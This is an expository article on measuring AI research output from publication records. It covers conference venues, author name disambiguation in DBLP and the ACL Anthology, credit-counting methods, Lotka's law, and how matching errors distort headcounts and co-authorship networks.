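# Measuring research productivity in AI from its papers: datasets, author names and the limits of counting

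## From published papers to counts of people and work

Bibliometrics is the quantitative study of publications, their authors and their citations. Researchers use it to learn how many people work in artificial intelligence, where they work, how much they publish and on what topics. They work from bibliographic indexes, which are databases in which each record describes one paper. A record gives the paper's title, its year and the names printed on it, and often the authors' employers and the works the paper cites. Because the records describe papers, researchers have to make several decisions before they can use them to count people or measure the work behind the papers.

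### Why the counts start from conferences

In most sciences, researchers publish finished work in journals. Computer scientists and most AI researchers prefer conferences, whose organisers send submissions out for peer review and publish the accepted papers as proceedings. In *Learning to Drive on the Wrong Side of the Road*, Bouma-Sims (2021) reports that conference papers made up 2,520,597 of the 4,893,920 publications in DBLP, a bibliography of computer science.

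Bouma-Sims traces computer scientists' preference for conferences over journals to the field's beginnings, using archives and interviews with eight professors who earned their doctorates in 1980 or 1985. Few people did computing research at first, and conferences kept them in touch. Researchers in industry valued a talk at a national meeting more than a journal publication. As the field grew, journals ran short of pages, while proceedings had room. By the late 1980s, reviewed proceedings circulated about as widely as journals, so a subfield whose most prestigious venue was a conference had little reason to change. Eight interviews are a small base for a history, but the account is consistent with an informal survey for a 1994 National Research Council report, in which a substantial majority of experimental computer scientists preferred conferences, mainly because they were quicker.

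In *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*, a 1999 memo for promotion committees from the US-based Computing Research Association (CRA), David Patterson, Lawrence Snyder and Jeffrey Ullman put the wait for publication at seven months for a conference paper and one to two years for a journal article. A conference paper also received four or five reviews, compared with two or three at a journal, and its authors presented it to their peers in person. However, conference papers had tight page limits, and there was little time to polish them. The CRA's advice has changed little since. In *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers*, Amato, Daescu and colleagues (2025) still call conferences the primary venue, on a par with journals or preferred to them.

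Conference papers are a minority of AI publications. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of AI statistics, charts about 124,000 journal articles on AI in 2024, against 62,000 conference papers and roughly as many papers in online repositories. (The report's text gives journals 62.8% of the total, but the charted numbers put their share at 47%.) Conference papers as a class do not clearly attract more citations either. *Analyzing the State of Computer Science Research with the DBLP Discovery Dataset* (2022) reviews earlier comparisons that disagree. Rahm, who looked only at selected, high-quality venues, found higher citation impact at conferences. Franceschet found it higher at journals, and Vrettas and Sanderson found a marginal difference between 195,513 conference papers and 108,600 journal papers. The case for counting conference papers therefore rests on the standing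 of a few leading conferences. A study limited to those conferences covers work that reviewers rated highly and omits most of the rest of the field.

### Choosing venues and collecting records

Turning published papers into statistics takes six steps: choose venues, collect their records, remove duplicates, match names to people, assign affiliations, and count. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) illustrate the first three in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, a study of whether AI topics grow gradually or in jumps. They chose five conferences, ACL for language processing, CVPR for computer vision, and ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS for machine learning, because a keyword search of a general database would have returned too much peripheral material now that AI terms appear in so many disciplines. They collected the accepted main-track papers from 2017 to 2025, then removed duplicates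 and any paper with neither keywords nor an abstract. This left 80,814 papers, with the annual total rising from 2,445 in 2017 to 19,800 in 2025. Because they were counting topics rather than people, they did not need to match names or assign affiliations.

Other studies cover different sets of conferences. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) also covers five leading conferences, but includes the general AI conferences AAAI and IJCAI instead of Khanbayov and Kurban's ACL and CVPR. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025) covers seven, including three language conferences but not ICML or CVPR. A vision researcher who publishes only at CVPR therefore appears in Khanbayov and Kurban's data but not in the other two datasets.

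Choosing which conference tracks to include can also mean choosing which subjects to include. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* excludes the NeurIPS Datasets and Benchmarks Track and several IJCAI tracks, including those for surveys, demonstrations, AI for Good and human-centred AI. That may be sensible for its purpose, but in a count of people, the same rule would leave out papers by those who build benchmarks or work on social applications.

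The choice of index also affects counts, especially of older papers. Kim (2018) notes in *Author-Based Analysis of Conference versus Journal Publication in Computer Science* that the large databases Scopus and Web of Science concentrated on journals and began to index proceedings only around the mid-2000s. An apparent surge in computing research at that time could therefore come from the change in indexing. Duplicates are a more recent problem. Authors often post a preprint, a version of the paper that they put online before or instead of formal publication, and the conference version follows months later. Unless someone merges the two records, the work is counted twice.

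### Matching names to people

Proceedings print names, but a name string, the author's name as printed on a paper, does not identify a person. It may be a homonym, a name that different people share, or a synonym, one of several names that the same person uses. *Recent Developments in Deep Learning-based Author Name Disambiguation* (Cappelli, Colavizza and Peroni, 2025) gives J.F. Kennedy and John Fitzgerald Kennedy as synonyms, and notes that one Chinese name can appear in a database as Mao Zedong or Mao Tse-tung. An ORCID iD, a permanent identifier that a researcher registers and attaches to their papers, could in theory settle such cases, but too few researchers use one. Indexes therefore rely on author name disambiguation, in which software or editors use co-authors, affiliations, venues and dates to decide which name strings refer to the same person, then gather that person's papers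 into an author profile.

Disambiguation can fail by lumping, which puts different people's papers in one profile, or by splitting, which spreads one person's papers over several. To score a system, researchers take papers whose authors they already know and check the system's profiles pair by pair. Cappelli, Colavizza and Peroni (2026), in *A precision-driven evaluation protocol for author name disambiguation*, write the two standard scores as

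pairwise precision = TP / (TP + FP)

pairwise recall = TP / (TP + FN)

where TP is the number of pairs that the system rightly puts in the same profile, FP the number it wrongly puts together, and FN the number it wrongly keeps apart. Lumping lowers precision and splitting lowers recall.

Suppose person A wrote three papers and person B wrote two, all under the same name. A's papers form three pairs and B's form one, so four pairs share an author. A system that puts all five papers in one profile makes ten pairs, four of them correct, so its precision is 4/10 and its recall is 4/4. A system that keeps B's papers together but splits A's into a profile of two and a profile of one makes two pairs, both correct. Its precision is 2/2, but its recall is 2/4 because it misses two of the four true pairs.

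These errors distort headcounts. Two people wrote the five papers, an average of 2.5 each. The lumped data show one author with five papers, and the split data show three authors with an average of 1.67. Many evaluations report only F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.57 for the lumped profile and 0.67 for the split ones. Readers cannot tell from these scores that one dataset has too few people and the other too many. Cappelli and colleagues mainly criticize F1 for not showing the direction of error.

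Large profiles also weigh heavily in pairwise scores, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of papers. A person with 100 papers contributes 4,950 pairs, while a person with two contributes only one. In an example from Cappelli and colleagues, merging five papers by one author with three by another creates 15 false pairs, and splitting a ten-paper author in half loses 25 true ones. A system could therefore score well overall and still get most authors with few papers wrong.

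They think lumping several people into one profile is usually a worse error than splitting one person across several, because lumping credits people with work they did not do and is harder to undo. That seems right for a library catalogue, but the preference is less obvious for anyone counting researchers, since splitting inflates the number of people and lumping reduces it.

### Assigning affiliations and dividing credit

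After identifying a paper's authors, analysts need to match them to employers and countries. Stanford HAI's AI Index takes its records from OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work. The country was unknown for 39.3% of AI publications in 2024. Otherwise, the AI Index counts a paper once for each country among its authors' affiliations, so a paper with two authors in the United States and one in China adds one to each country's total.

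This is whole counting, which gives every author (or, here, every country) a full paper's credit. Fractional counting divides one paper's credit among its authors, usually equally. A researcher with four papers that have 2, 4, 4 and 8 authors has a total of 4 by whole counting and 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 1.125 by fractional counting. A colleague who wrote two papers alone has 2 by either method, so ranks below the first researcher on whole counts but above on fractional ones.

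*A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) notes a common criticism of whole counting, that the totals for all countries exceed the number of papers in the world. It also reports an argument that whole counting measures participation in research, while fractional counting measures contribution to it. Most analysts still use whole counting, according to *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method* (2015), which favours fractional counting for many purposes. Part of the resistance to fractional counting is intuitive, since researchers may feel that a joint paper matters as much to their life's work as one they wrote alone.

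In a sample of 99 bibliometric studies, Gauffriau found that the choice of counting method could affect the results of two thirds. Many studies nonetheless give no reason for the method they use. In a later review, *Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970-2018*, Gauffriau (2020) found 32 distinct methods, most of them refinements that give more credit to some positions in the author list than to others.

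Dividing credit equally among authors is also a convention. Abramo and D'Angelo (2014), in *How do you define and measure research productivity?*, call equal fractional counting invalid in any field where the order of names has meaning. This objection is hard to address in AI because customs differ within computing. Amato and colleagues observe that many subfields list authors by contribution, that theorists list them alphabetically, and that some groups put the senior author last. A formula that gives first authors more credit would be fair in subfields that order names by contribution, but would favor people with surnames early in the alphabet where names are listed alphabetically.

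### Lotka's law

Whichever way the credit falls, it falls unevenly. The classic evidence is by the statistician Alfred Lotka. Lotka (1926), in *The frequency distribution of scientific productivity*, took the index of *Chemical Abstracts* for 1907 to 1916, restricted himself to surnames beginning with A or B, and counted how many names had one entry, how many had two, and so on. Of 6,891 names, 3,991 had a single entry, 1,059 had two and 493 had three. He did the same with a history of physics that listed only outstanding contributions, and the 1,325 names there followed nearly the same curve. His general formula is

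xⁿ · y = C

where y is the number of people who made x contributions, and n and C are constants. When n is 2, the number of people with two papers is a quarter of the number with one, the number with three is a ninth, and so on. If y is a share of all authors, the shares must sum to 1, which fixes C at 6/π², or about 0.61: some 60% of authors write one paper. Lotka estimated n at 1.888 for the chemists and 2.021 for the physicists.

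At the other end of the curve, about seventy of the chemists, 1% of the names, had more than thirty entries each. Together they had around 3,800 of the 22,934 entries, almost as many as the 3,991 people with one entry each. The most prolific, the biochemist Emil Abderhalden, had 346 in ten years.

Lotka left those seventy out when he fitted his line, on the grounds that the numbers fluctuated too much beyond thirty entries. Bensman and Smolinsky (2016), in *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity*, object that the distinctive features of such a distribution appear at its far end, and that statisticians now distrust his method of fitting a straight line to logarithms. The broad shape of the distribution is much more reliable than the exact inverse square, which has not held everywhere. *Testing Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity in the Scholarly Publications* (2021),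 which tests the law on AI papers, lists several literatures that depart from it, including library science, where Schorr proposed an inverse fourth power.

Even the shape of the productivity curve depends on how papers are credited and how names are matched. Lotka counted names in an index and credited each joint paper only to its senior author, so a junior chemist with ten joint papers might not appear at all. He noted that Abderhalden had help in producing his total. Name errors distort both ends of the curve. Splitting one person's record turns a productive author into several occasional ones, and merging different people's records can create a prolific author who does not exist.

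### Output, productivity, influence and effort

Lotka used the word "productivity" in his title, but he measured output, the number of papers produced. Productivity is output relative to an input such as researchers, time or money. Abramo and D'Angelo complain that bibliometricians have confused the two since at least Lotka's day, and that the usual measure, papers per researcher, would make economic sense only if all papers had the same value.

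Output is the easiest quantity to get from paper counts. Measuring it requires complete records for the chosen venues and, for individuals, accurate profiles. It doesn't count software, chips and datasets unless someone also wrote a paper about them. This omission matters because, according to the 1999 CRA memo, experimental computer scientists share the software or hardware they build and see this as a more effective way to convey ideas than publishing in a journal.

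Measuring productivity means comparing output with the work and resources that went into it. The crudest measure in *Career advancement and scientific performance in universities* (2018) divides a scientist's publications by the full-time equivalent of their work over the same period. If two people each publish six papers in three years, one doing research full time and the other half time, their rates are two and four papers per full-time year. A fuller measure would also account for salaries, assistants and equipment, which in AI includes computing hardware. Abramo and D'Angelo, who study Italian universities, mostly lack such figures, so they have to assume that people in the same field have similar hours and resources. They can identify who is in the same field because Italy assigns every professor to one of 370 official disciplines, an arrangement they believe is unique.

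Influence is a paper's effect on later work, usually estimated from citations. More output does not always mean more influence. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* counts 12,786 papers at AAAI and 7,691 at ICLR, but 713,125 citations for AAAI and 1,771,388 for ICLR, or about 56 per paper against 230. A few famous papers can raise such an average considerably, older papers have had more time to collect citations, and some citations are there to criticise. To use citations fairly, an analyst must at least compare each paper with others from the same year and field. The CRA memo gave more weight to letters from people who knew the work.

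Effort is the labour and money that go into research, whether or not it leads to a paper. Measuring it would require time records and budgets, including those of failed projects. For individual scientists, *National research assessment exercises* (2018) reports a complete lack of data on hours of research or other inputs. Papers are a poor substitute because the work behind each one varies so much. Amato and colleagues note that in some areas of computing an entire PhD yields two or three papers, while in others a student may publish several in a year. One topic may therefore have twice as many papers as another even though fewer people spent less time on it.

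## Indexes kept by hand: DBLP and the ACL Anthology

Researchers can copy a complete list of a conference's papers from its proceedings website, but for author profiles they depend on bibliographic indexes. Two indexes that cover AI, DBLP and the ACL Anthology, have editors who correct the records by hand. DBLP covers computer science. Michael Ley started it at the University of Trier in 1993, and the research centre Schloss Dagstuhl now runs it. The ACL Anthology covers research on language processing.

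### Building a dataset from proceedings

For *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Kevin Coakley and three colleagues collected 56,800 papers from the conferences' own sites. They wanted every main-track paper from AAAI, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI and NeurIPS between 2014 and 2024, and each conference needed its own procedure. For ICML, they took everything in the official proceedings. For AAAI, they kept only the main technical tracks, because AAAI also publishes student abstracts, demonstrations, a doctoral consortium and the papers of two affiliated conferences.

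ICLR papers were harder to collect. The team used archived web pages for 2014 to 2016 and, from 2017, the database of OpenReview, the site where ICLR runs its peer review. That database includes failed submissions, and the name of the field holding the final decision changed from year to year. The team left out workshop papers and kept only submissions whose final decision was not a rejection. Selecting papers this way can let in withdrawn ones if their records show no rejection, so a useful check is to compare the result with the conference's reported number of accepted papers.

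A gap in the calendar caused a different problem. IJCAI held no conference in 2014, the first year of the study.

| Papers | 2014 | 2015 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI | 447 | 651 | 2,331 |
| ICLR | 38 | 31 | 2,260 |
| ICML | 310 | 270 | 2,610 |
| IJCAI | none | 569 | 790 |
| NeurIPS | 411 | 403 | 4,035 |
| All five | 1,206 | 1,924 | 12,026 |
| Without IJCAI | 1,206 | 1,355 | 11,236 |

The study reports a tenfold increase, from 1,206 papers to 12,026, but the first count covers four conferences and the second covers five. Leaving IJCAI out of both years gives a factor of 9.3 and lowers average annual growth only slightly, from about 26% to 25%. The effect on a single year's growth is much larger. Between 2014 and 2015, the five-conference total rose by 60%, while the total for the four conferences that met in both years rose by 12%.

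The gap also affects the measured share of theoretical papers. According to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, this share rose from 10% in 2014 to a peak of 15% in 2015, then fell to 6% by 2024. But 24% of IJCAI's 2015 papers were theoretical, compared with about 11% at the other four conferences, so most of the rise comes from adding IJCAI to the data. Starting the series in 2015 avoids the problem, though the growth factor is then 6.3 over nine years.

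Collecting papers site by site is practical for five conferences, but for a wider study DBLP saves a lot of work because anyone can download the whole index as one file. Its editors add all the papers in a proceedings volume at the same time, as Müller, Reitz and Roy (2017) explain in *Data sets for author name disambiguation*, so an edition should be either complete or absent. The file changes daily as editors correct it, so two analysts who download it a month apart may get different profiles. DBLP's staff keep monthly snapshots for this reason, and since 2024 each has had a DOI, a permanent identifier that a study can cite. In a user survey that DBLP published in April 2026, only 38.9% of respondents knew about the DOIs.

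DBLP also includes preprints from the repository arXiv, under the heading CoRR, and these are easy to mistake for journal articles. rankdblp, a third-party site that ranks authors from DBLP data, makes this mistake. Its *Wei Wang* page lists one researcher of that name with 27 papers, 15 of them in journals, but at least three of the 15 are CoRR preprints whose author lists reappear, nearly unchanged, on papers at AAAI 2026. In one pair, a co-author's name is spelled Shuqing Cao on the preprint and Shuqin Cao on the conference paper, so software that looked for identical names would miss the match.

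An analyst who only wants conference papers can delete every CoRR record. One who also wants work that never reached a conference has to match each preprint to its conference version, if one exists. Kim (2018) did similar matching in *Evaluating Author Name Disambiguation for Digital Libraries* to link other collections to DBLP. Kim compared lower-cased titles without punctuation, along with year, venue and author names, and searched the web to choose between records when several fitted. A preprint's year and venue often differ from those of the conference version, so matching depends mainly on the title and author names, and authors sometimes change the title.

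DBLP's main gap has been affiliations. Its author pages often note where a person works, but that may not be where they worked when they wrote a given paper. According to dblp's *Institutions as first-class citizens*, the index began recording the affiliations printed on papers in 2026, and users can now filter publications by institution. Publishers often, but not always, include affiliations in the metadata they send.

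The alternative is to read affiliations off the papers. Coakley's team gave the text of each paper to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model and asked, among other things, whether any author worked in industry. On 160 randomly chosen papers that the team had labelled by hand, the model's answers had a precision of 93% and a recall of 97%. The team estimated the cost of feeding in all 56,800 papers at about $222. They had hoped to separate papers written entirely in industry from collaborations with universities, but the 400 papers they used to develop their questions included only 11 industry-only papers, too few for a reliable test. The dataset therefore shows whether industry took part in a paper but gives little information about the extent of its involvement.

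Analysts have often taken citation data from sources other than DBLP. Kim used a citation network that the team behind AMiner, an academic search system, had built for DBLP's papers. DBLP itself now offers open citation links for most of its publications, although its maintainers say very few people seem to know about them.

### How DBLP assigns names

When a new paper arrives, DBLP's software compares each author name with the names in existing profiles, using several measures of string similarity. It ranks the likely profiles by whether they share co-authors with the new paper, and an editor checks the ranking before assigning the paper. If no profile is convincing, DBLP creates a new one. If the paper gives only initials and the profile has a full name, DBLP uses the full name. It did this for 10.6% of the author entries it added between 2011 and 2015, so the name in a DBLP record may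 not be the one printed on the paper.

Müller and colleagues, one of whom works at DBLP, acknowledge that with more than 1,000 new publications a day in 2016, the editors could not look closely at each name and a significant number of errors got through.

DBLP runs a second check over the whole index every day. If two profiles with different names have a co-author in common, they may belong to one person, and an editor decides whether to merge them. To find the opposite error, a profile that mixes two people's work, DBLP checks whether the profile's co-authors are still connected through joint papers when the profile is removed. Suppose a profile has papers with Ann, Bo and Carla, who also publish with one another, and papers with Dev and Elif, who publish together but never with the other three. Without the profile, the co-authors fall into two unconnected groups, which suggests that it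 contains two people's work. Human review matters because one person who changed jobs and collaborators would produce the same pattern, and two namesakes with a mutual co-author would look like one person.

In 2015 DBLP merged an average of 32.2 pairs of profiles a day and split 5.3. This may be partly because DBLP opens a new profile when it is unsure who wrote a paper, which creates pairs that editors later have to merge. Profiles that combine papers by different people may also be harder to notice. Editors split a profile when an author complains or when they can prove a strong suspicion, according to DBLP, and many homonyms (different people with the same name) remain undetected.

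### The four-digit numbers

Once DBLP's editors know that two people's names match character for character, they add a four-digit number to each, as in Chen Li 0002 and Chen Li 0007. DBLP treats John Smith, J. Smith and Jöhn Smîth as three different names, so they need no numbers.

Analysts go wrong with names that have no number. dblp's *Why are some names followed by a four digit number?* explains that a plain "Chen Li" is normally a holding page for papers that nobody has yet assigned to a particular Chen Li. But in DBLP's early years the plain name could be a real person's profile, and some of those profiles survive. By dblp's rule of thumb, the plain page is probably a holding page if there is a number 0001 and the plain page has no homepage link or affiliation. If the numbers start at 0002, or the plain page has personal details, it probably belongs to someone.

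*Name disambiguation suffixes in dblp* (Reitz, 2020) reports that in March 2020 DBLP had bibliographies for almost 2.5 million people, and that its editors had identified 223 people called Wei Wang, more than for any other name. By 2026 the numbers on DBLP's *Wei Wang* page ran to 0525, with seven missing, which makes 518 identified people, over twice as many as six years earlier. Most of that increase probably reflects better identification rather than an influx of new researchers called Wei Wang. Some of the 518 may still be the same person. Numbers 0200, 0203 and 0330 are all listed at the same laboratory at North China Electric Power University, though a shared affiliation isn't enough to tell whether they are one researcher or three.

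The holding page for the name Wei Wang had 1,033 numbered journal entries in 2026, on subjects from kidney cancer to defects in navel oranges. This total counts some papers twice. Two mathematicians called Wei Wang wrote a paper together on Haemers' conjecture, and the page lists it once for each of them. Anyone who treats the page as one person's record gets an author with three times the output of Emil Abderhalden, the most prolific chemist in Lotka's data, from journal entries alone. The mistake is easy to make. The *Wei Wang* page in IR Anthology, an index of information retrieval research, lists papers on crowdfunding, on protecting neural networks and on the structure of scientific articles under one name.

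Dropping the numbers is worse. DBLP usually hides them on its web pages and in BibTeX, a common format for exporting references, so a dataset made from either merges all 518 people and the holding page. The downloadable XML file keeps the numbers. Deleting every name without a number would not work either, because most names have never needed one. In 2020, only 38,822 bibliographies, under 2% of the total, had a number, although dblp (2020) found at least one numbered author on 9% of publications.

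A sensible approach is to treat a plain name as a holding page only if numbered versions exist, and to apply the rule of thumb to the older cases. Papers on holding pages can stay in each conference's total but should be left out of the counts for individuals. Those individual counts will still be biased against people with common names, whose profiles are missing some of their papers. This particularly affects Chinese researchers. Müller and colleagues cite an estimate that about 21% of the Chinese-speaking population has the surname Wang, Zhang or Li.

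### Kim's test of DBLP in 2018

Kim tested the accuracy of DBLP's author profiles against eight sets of names whose owners were already known or could be inferred. The test used DBLP as it stood in September 2017, when it listed about 3.7 million conference and journal papers.

Four of the sets came from other research teams, which had identified each paper's authors by hand from evidence such as homepages, email addresses and affiliations. A fifth consisted of 707,137 names in DBLP that were linked to ORCID iDs. Kim drew two smaller sets from it, one of homonyms and one of synonyms. The last contained almost six million pairs of matching names from papers where one cited the other, on the assumption that authors often cite themselves. This set could only test recall, which was 0.989.

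To score the other seven, Kim sorted the names into blocks with the same first initial and surname, so that Mark Newman and Mike Newman fell in one block and Jake Newman in another. Kim then calculated pairwise precision, recall and F1 for each block and averaged them. (Because of the averaging, the F1 scores below do not follow directly from the precision and recall beside them.)

| Test set | Names | Precision | Recall | F1 |
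|---|---|---|---|---|
| PENN | 5,018 | 0.962 | 0.958 | 0.959 |
| KISTI | 41,358 | 0.895 | 0.969 | 0.917 |
| QIAN | 6,567 | 0.946 | 0.963 | 0.951 |
| AMINER | 6,722 | 0.518 | 0.933 | 0.592 |
| All ORCID-linked names | 707,137 | 0.997 | 0.989 | 0.990 |
| ORCID homonyms | 45,786 | 0.851 | 0.983 | 0.889 |
| ORCID synonyms | 62,686 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 0.947 |

DBLP did well on three of the hand-labelled sets, with F1 between 0.92 and 0.96. On the fourth, AMINER, its precision was 0.52, so in an average block roughly half the pairs of papers it attributed to one person were by different people.

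The reason is how the teams chose which names to include. The PENN, KISTI and QIAN teams collected names with the same first initial and surname, and the full first name is enough to separate many of them. The AMINER team collected names that were identical in full. Müller and colleagues examined the original datasets and found that 80% of the names in AMINER belonged to more than one person, compared with 30% in QIAN and 15% in KISTI. AMINER therefore tests the hardest cases and is a poor measure of how DBLP handles an ordinary name.

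The ORCID results show the same effect within a single source. Precision was 0.997 across all the linked names, but 0.85 for the homonyms. Most of the full set was easy, since simply matching surnames and initials gave an F1 of 0.96, not far below DBLP's 0.99. Averaging by block made the set easier still, because 83% of the blocks held ten names or fewer and each counted as much as the largest block, which held 838.

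The overall score is the better guide to the typical number of papers per author, because most researchers do not share their exact name with another. The homonym scores matter more for a list of the most prolific authors, because errors that combine several people's papers under one name, even if rare, collect at the top of the list.

Some of the high scores may overstate DBLP's accuracy. PENN, KISTI and QIAN all drew on DBLP's own records, and Müller and colleagues report that some errors in PENN seem to come from accepting DBLP's assignments without checking them. QIAN also includes parts of PENN and AMINER, so it is not a fully independent test. DBLP's editors use ORCID iDs to correct profiles, according to dblp's *8 million publications*, so a test against the ORCID set may partly compare the index with its own corrections.

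Müller and colleagues made a cleaner comparison with zbMATH, an index of mathematics whose editors also identify authors. They took 2,886 author entries that staff at both indexes had assigned by hand and measured how closely the two groupings agreed. The F1 score was 99.5%. This version of F1 rates each entry's group and averages the results, which gives large profiles less weight than counting pairs does. The result is strong evidence that the editors are reliable when they examine a name, but it does not cover the many names they have never examined.

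Kim's scores are now nine years out of date and could be too high or too low. DBLP has numbered many more homonyms since then, which should have raised its precision, but its editors are falling behind. DBLP reports that daily requests for corrections and additions rose by 53.3% from 2024 to 2025, partly because OpenReview now uses its data heavily, while the size of the team hardly changed. Hundreds of requests are waiting, some for months. In the 2026 survey, 74.7% of the 316 people who completed it were satisfied with how DBLP tells authors apart. That measures opinion rather than accuracy, and users who check only their own page and those of a few colleagues would not necessarily notice errors elsewhere.

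### Verified and unverified authors in the ACL Anthology

The ACL Anthology is more open about uncertainty. *Names in the ACL Anthology* (2026) describes a system in which every author page is either verified or unverified, and the web address of an unverified page ends in "unverified".

An author becomes verified when a paper arrives with their ORCID iD attached, or when an editor separates people with similar names or merges the names one person has used. For everyone else, software creates a page from the name alone. It converts the name to lower case, replaces spaces with hyphens and removes accents and punctuation, then gathers the papers that match.

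If two people share a name, the editors add an institution to each person's ID, usually the one where the author earned or expects to earn their highest degree. In the documentation's example, two people called Alex Smith have the IDs alex-smith-stanford and alex-smith-tsinghua. These IDs are easier to recognise than DBLP's numbers and, more usefully for an analyst, nobody has to guess from where a number sequence starts whether a page is a holding page or a person.

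On its automatic pages, DBLP treats names with and without accents as different until an editor joins them, so it tends to split the papers of someone whose publishers sometimes drop the accents. The Anthology's software treats these names as the same, so it tends to combine the papers of two people whose names differ only in an accent.

Counting only the verified authors would not give a random sample. Authors are verified because they have an ORCID iD that reached the Anthology or because they came to an editor's attention, often after someone reported a mistake. Both are more likely for people who are still publishing. An analyst could report results for verified authors and for all authors. A large difference between the two would be a warning that name errors or the choice of sample may be affecting the result.

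### Missing ORCID iDs and changed names

Kim reports that DBLP had links to 115,843 ORCID iDs in September 2017. That was less than 7% of the 1.7 million author profiles it had held eighteen months earlier. Coverage has grown since, and Reitz credits ORCID data with part of the rise in numbered names up to 2020.

Authors without an iD probably include people who left research before registration began and students who published one paper and moved on. Others have an iD but did not enter it when submitting their paper, which is why the Anthology asks authors to add it to their OpenReview accounts. A study limited to authors with iDs would therefore miss many people with only one paper, a group that made up about 60% of Lotka's chemists, and its average output per person would probably be too high. The iDs can also be wrong. dblp gets them from ORCID's annual data release and from publishers,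 finds errors in both sources, and cleans the data by hand before using it.

A name change can split one person's papers between two records unless someone links the names. DBLP keeps former names, nicknames and other variants as aliases of a single author, and in 2017 its list contained 39,152 pairs of equivalent names. Kim had to get the list from DBLP's staff and merge the names before running the test. An analyst who skips this step will count some people twice. The Anthology leaves each name as it appears on the paper's PDF and groups the variants on a verified page. An ORCID iD on a new paper does not identify the author's older papers without one, so an author who has changed their name may still need to ask an editor to link the two names.

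These errors affect some researchers more than others. People who change their name on marriage, or whose names have several spellings in the Latin alphabet, are at risk of having their work split between two profiles. Müller and colleagues found more than a dozen spellings of one mathematician's surname in zbMATH, including Pukal's'kyj, Pukalskyj and Pukalsky. The Anthology's software would treat the first two as the same name because it ignores apostrophes, but would give the third its own page.

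Some authors vary their names on purpose. Müller and colleagues cite research by McKay, who found that people do this to keep different areas of their work apart, to hide their gender or to avoid confusion with a namesake. A complete count would have to link these names, which may be what the author was trying to prevent.

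## Matching names automatically: from initials to Semantic Scholar

DBLP's editors struggle to keep up with the papers in one field. Indexes that cover all of science rely mainly on software to match names to people. The simplest software uses only the name, which it reduces to a surname and one or more initials, and counts everyone with the same surname and initials as one person.

### Newman's two rules

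The physicist Mark Newman used this method in *The structure of scientific collaboration networks* (2001) to study co-authorship networks, in which each scientist is a point and a line joins any two who have written a paper together. He found that these networks form "small worlds", in which a short chain of co-authors typically connects two scientists picked at random.

In *Who is the best connected scientist?*, Newman points out that it is hard to count the authors in a database because different people can share a name and one person can publish under several. His databases ranged from MEDLINE, a biomedical index with about a million authors, to NCSTRL, a computer science collection with about ten thousand. He built the coauthorship network for each database twice. One version identified people by surname and first initial, which merges Mark Newman with Mike Newman. The other used all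 the initials, which separates more people but counts Mark E. Newman and Mark Newman as two authors even if they are the same man. Newman took the two author counts as lower and upper bounds on the true number, and thought the upper one was substantially too high.

The true number of authors does not always fall between the two totals. Wei Wang has only one given-name initial, so both rules count the 518 people in DBLP with that name as a single W. Wang. The two bounds for this name are therefore the same, and both are too low by hundreds of people.

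Matching by initials does better on ordinary names. Milojević (2013), in *Accuracy of simple, initials-based methods for author name disambiguation*, simulated the literature of five disciplines, so the true author of every paper was known. The first-initial rule correctly identified 97% of authors. The all-initials rule was typically "two times less accurate", which presumably means about twice as many errors. It does worse despite using more information because many people include their middle initial on only some of their papers. Milojević also proposed a compromise between the two rules that accounts for how common a surname is and the size of the dataset.

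A rate of 97% may be good enough to estimate the size of a discipline, but is less adequate for a list of leading authors, where errors on common names are concentrated.

Kim and Kim (2021), in *Effect of forename string on author name disambiguation*, varied the share of records with full first names and found that a higher share substantially improved both simple matching and machine learning. Machine learning had its clearest advantage over simple matching when many records gave only initials or many people shared a name. They suggest recovering missing first names by linking the records to another database.

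### How name errors distort networks and output

*Has Large-Scale Named-Entity Network Analysis Been Resting on a Flawed Assumption?* (Fegley and Torvik, 2013) measured how much these mistakes matter. It compared networks built from disambiguated names with versions that contained lumping or splitting errors, using data from 2003 to 2007 on biomedical authors and inventors on US patents. Splitting had relatively little effect on the usual network measures, but lumping changed them drastically. Identifying biomedical authors by surname and two initials reduced the clustering coefficient from 0.265 to 0.066 and degree assortativity from 0.763 to 0.06.

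A person's clustering coefficient is, roughly, the share of their co-author pairs who have also written a paper together. Suppose two people are called J. Park, and each has two co-authors who have also written a paper together. The share is 100% for both. Merging the two Parks produces one person with four co-authors, who form six pairs. Only two of those pairs have written a paper together, so the share drops to 33%.

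Degree assortativity measures whether people with many co-authors tend to work with others who also have many. The merged Park seems to have many co-authors, but most of those co-authors have few, which lowers the measured assortativity. The merge also falsely links two groups that have never had contact, so chains of co-authors across the network get shorter.

Newman's networks must have contained some errors of this kind, which would have made scientists look closer together and less clustered than they were. His finding that scientists cluster is therefore fairly safe, but some of the short chains between them may have run through several people counted as one. A study looking for the best-connected scientist could also mistake several people with a common surname for one person with many coauthors.

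Lumping similarly inflates measured output. If 20 people called Y. Zhang write three papers each, the merged record has 60 papers and ranks above a single author with 40. Splitting matters more here than in a network, because dividing the 40-paper author into two records of 20 would push a leading researcher down the ranking.

### Scoring pairs of papers by rule

A better method has to use evidence other than the name. Caron and Van Eck built one such system for Leiden University's copy of the Web of Science, and D'Angelo and van Eck (2020) explain its rules in *Collecting large-scale publication data at the level of individual researchers*. The program first groups similar names, so that Andrea Cesare Grosso, Andrea Grosso and Anna Grosso all fall under "Grosso, A". It then compares every pair of papers in the group and gives points to pairs.

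A shared email address adds 100 points. A match on country and city adds 4, rising to 10 if the organisation and department match too. One shared co-author adds 4 points and three or more add 10, but the program roughly halves these if a paper has 50 authors or more, since belonging to the same large collaboration is weak evidence that two records belong to the same person. Conflicting initials subtract 10 points. Shared grants, similar journals and citation links also add to the score.

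If the total passes a threshold, the program links the two papers, and it attributes all papers connected by a chain of links to one author. It can group papers 1 and 4 without any direct evidence, because 1 resembles 2, 2 resembles 3 and 3 resembles 4. When there is too little evidence for a link, the papers stay apart, so the system tends to split one person's work across several author records. According to D'Angelo and van Eck, most disambiguation methods favour precision over recall, and their results are not ready for evaluating individuals until someone merges the split records.

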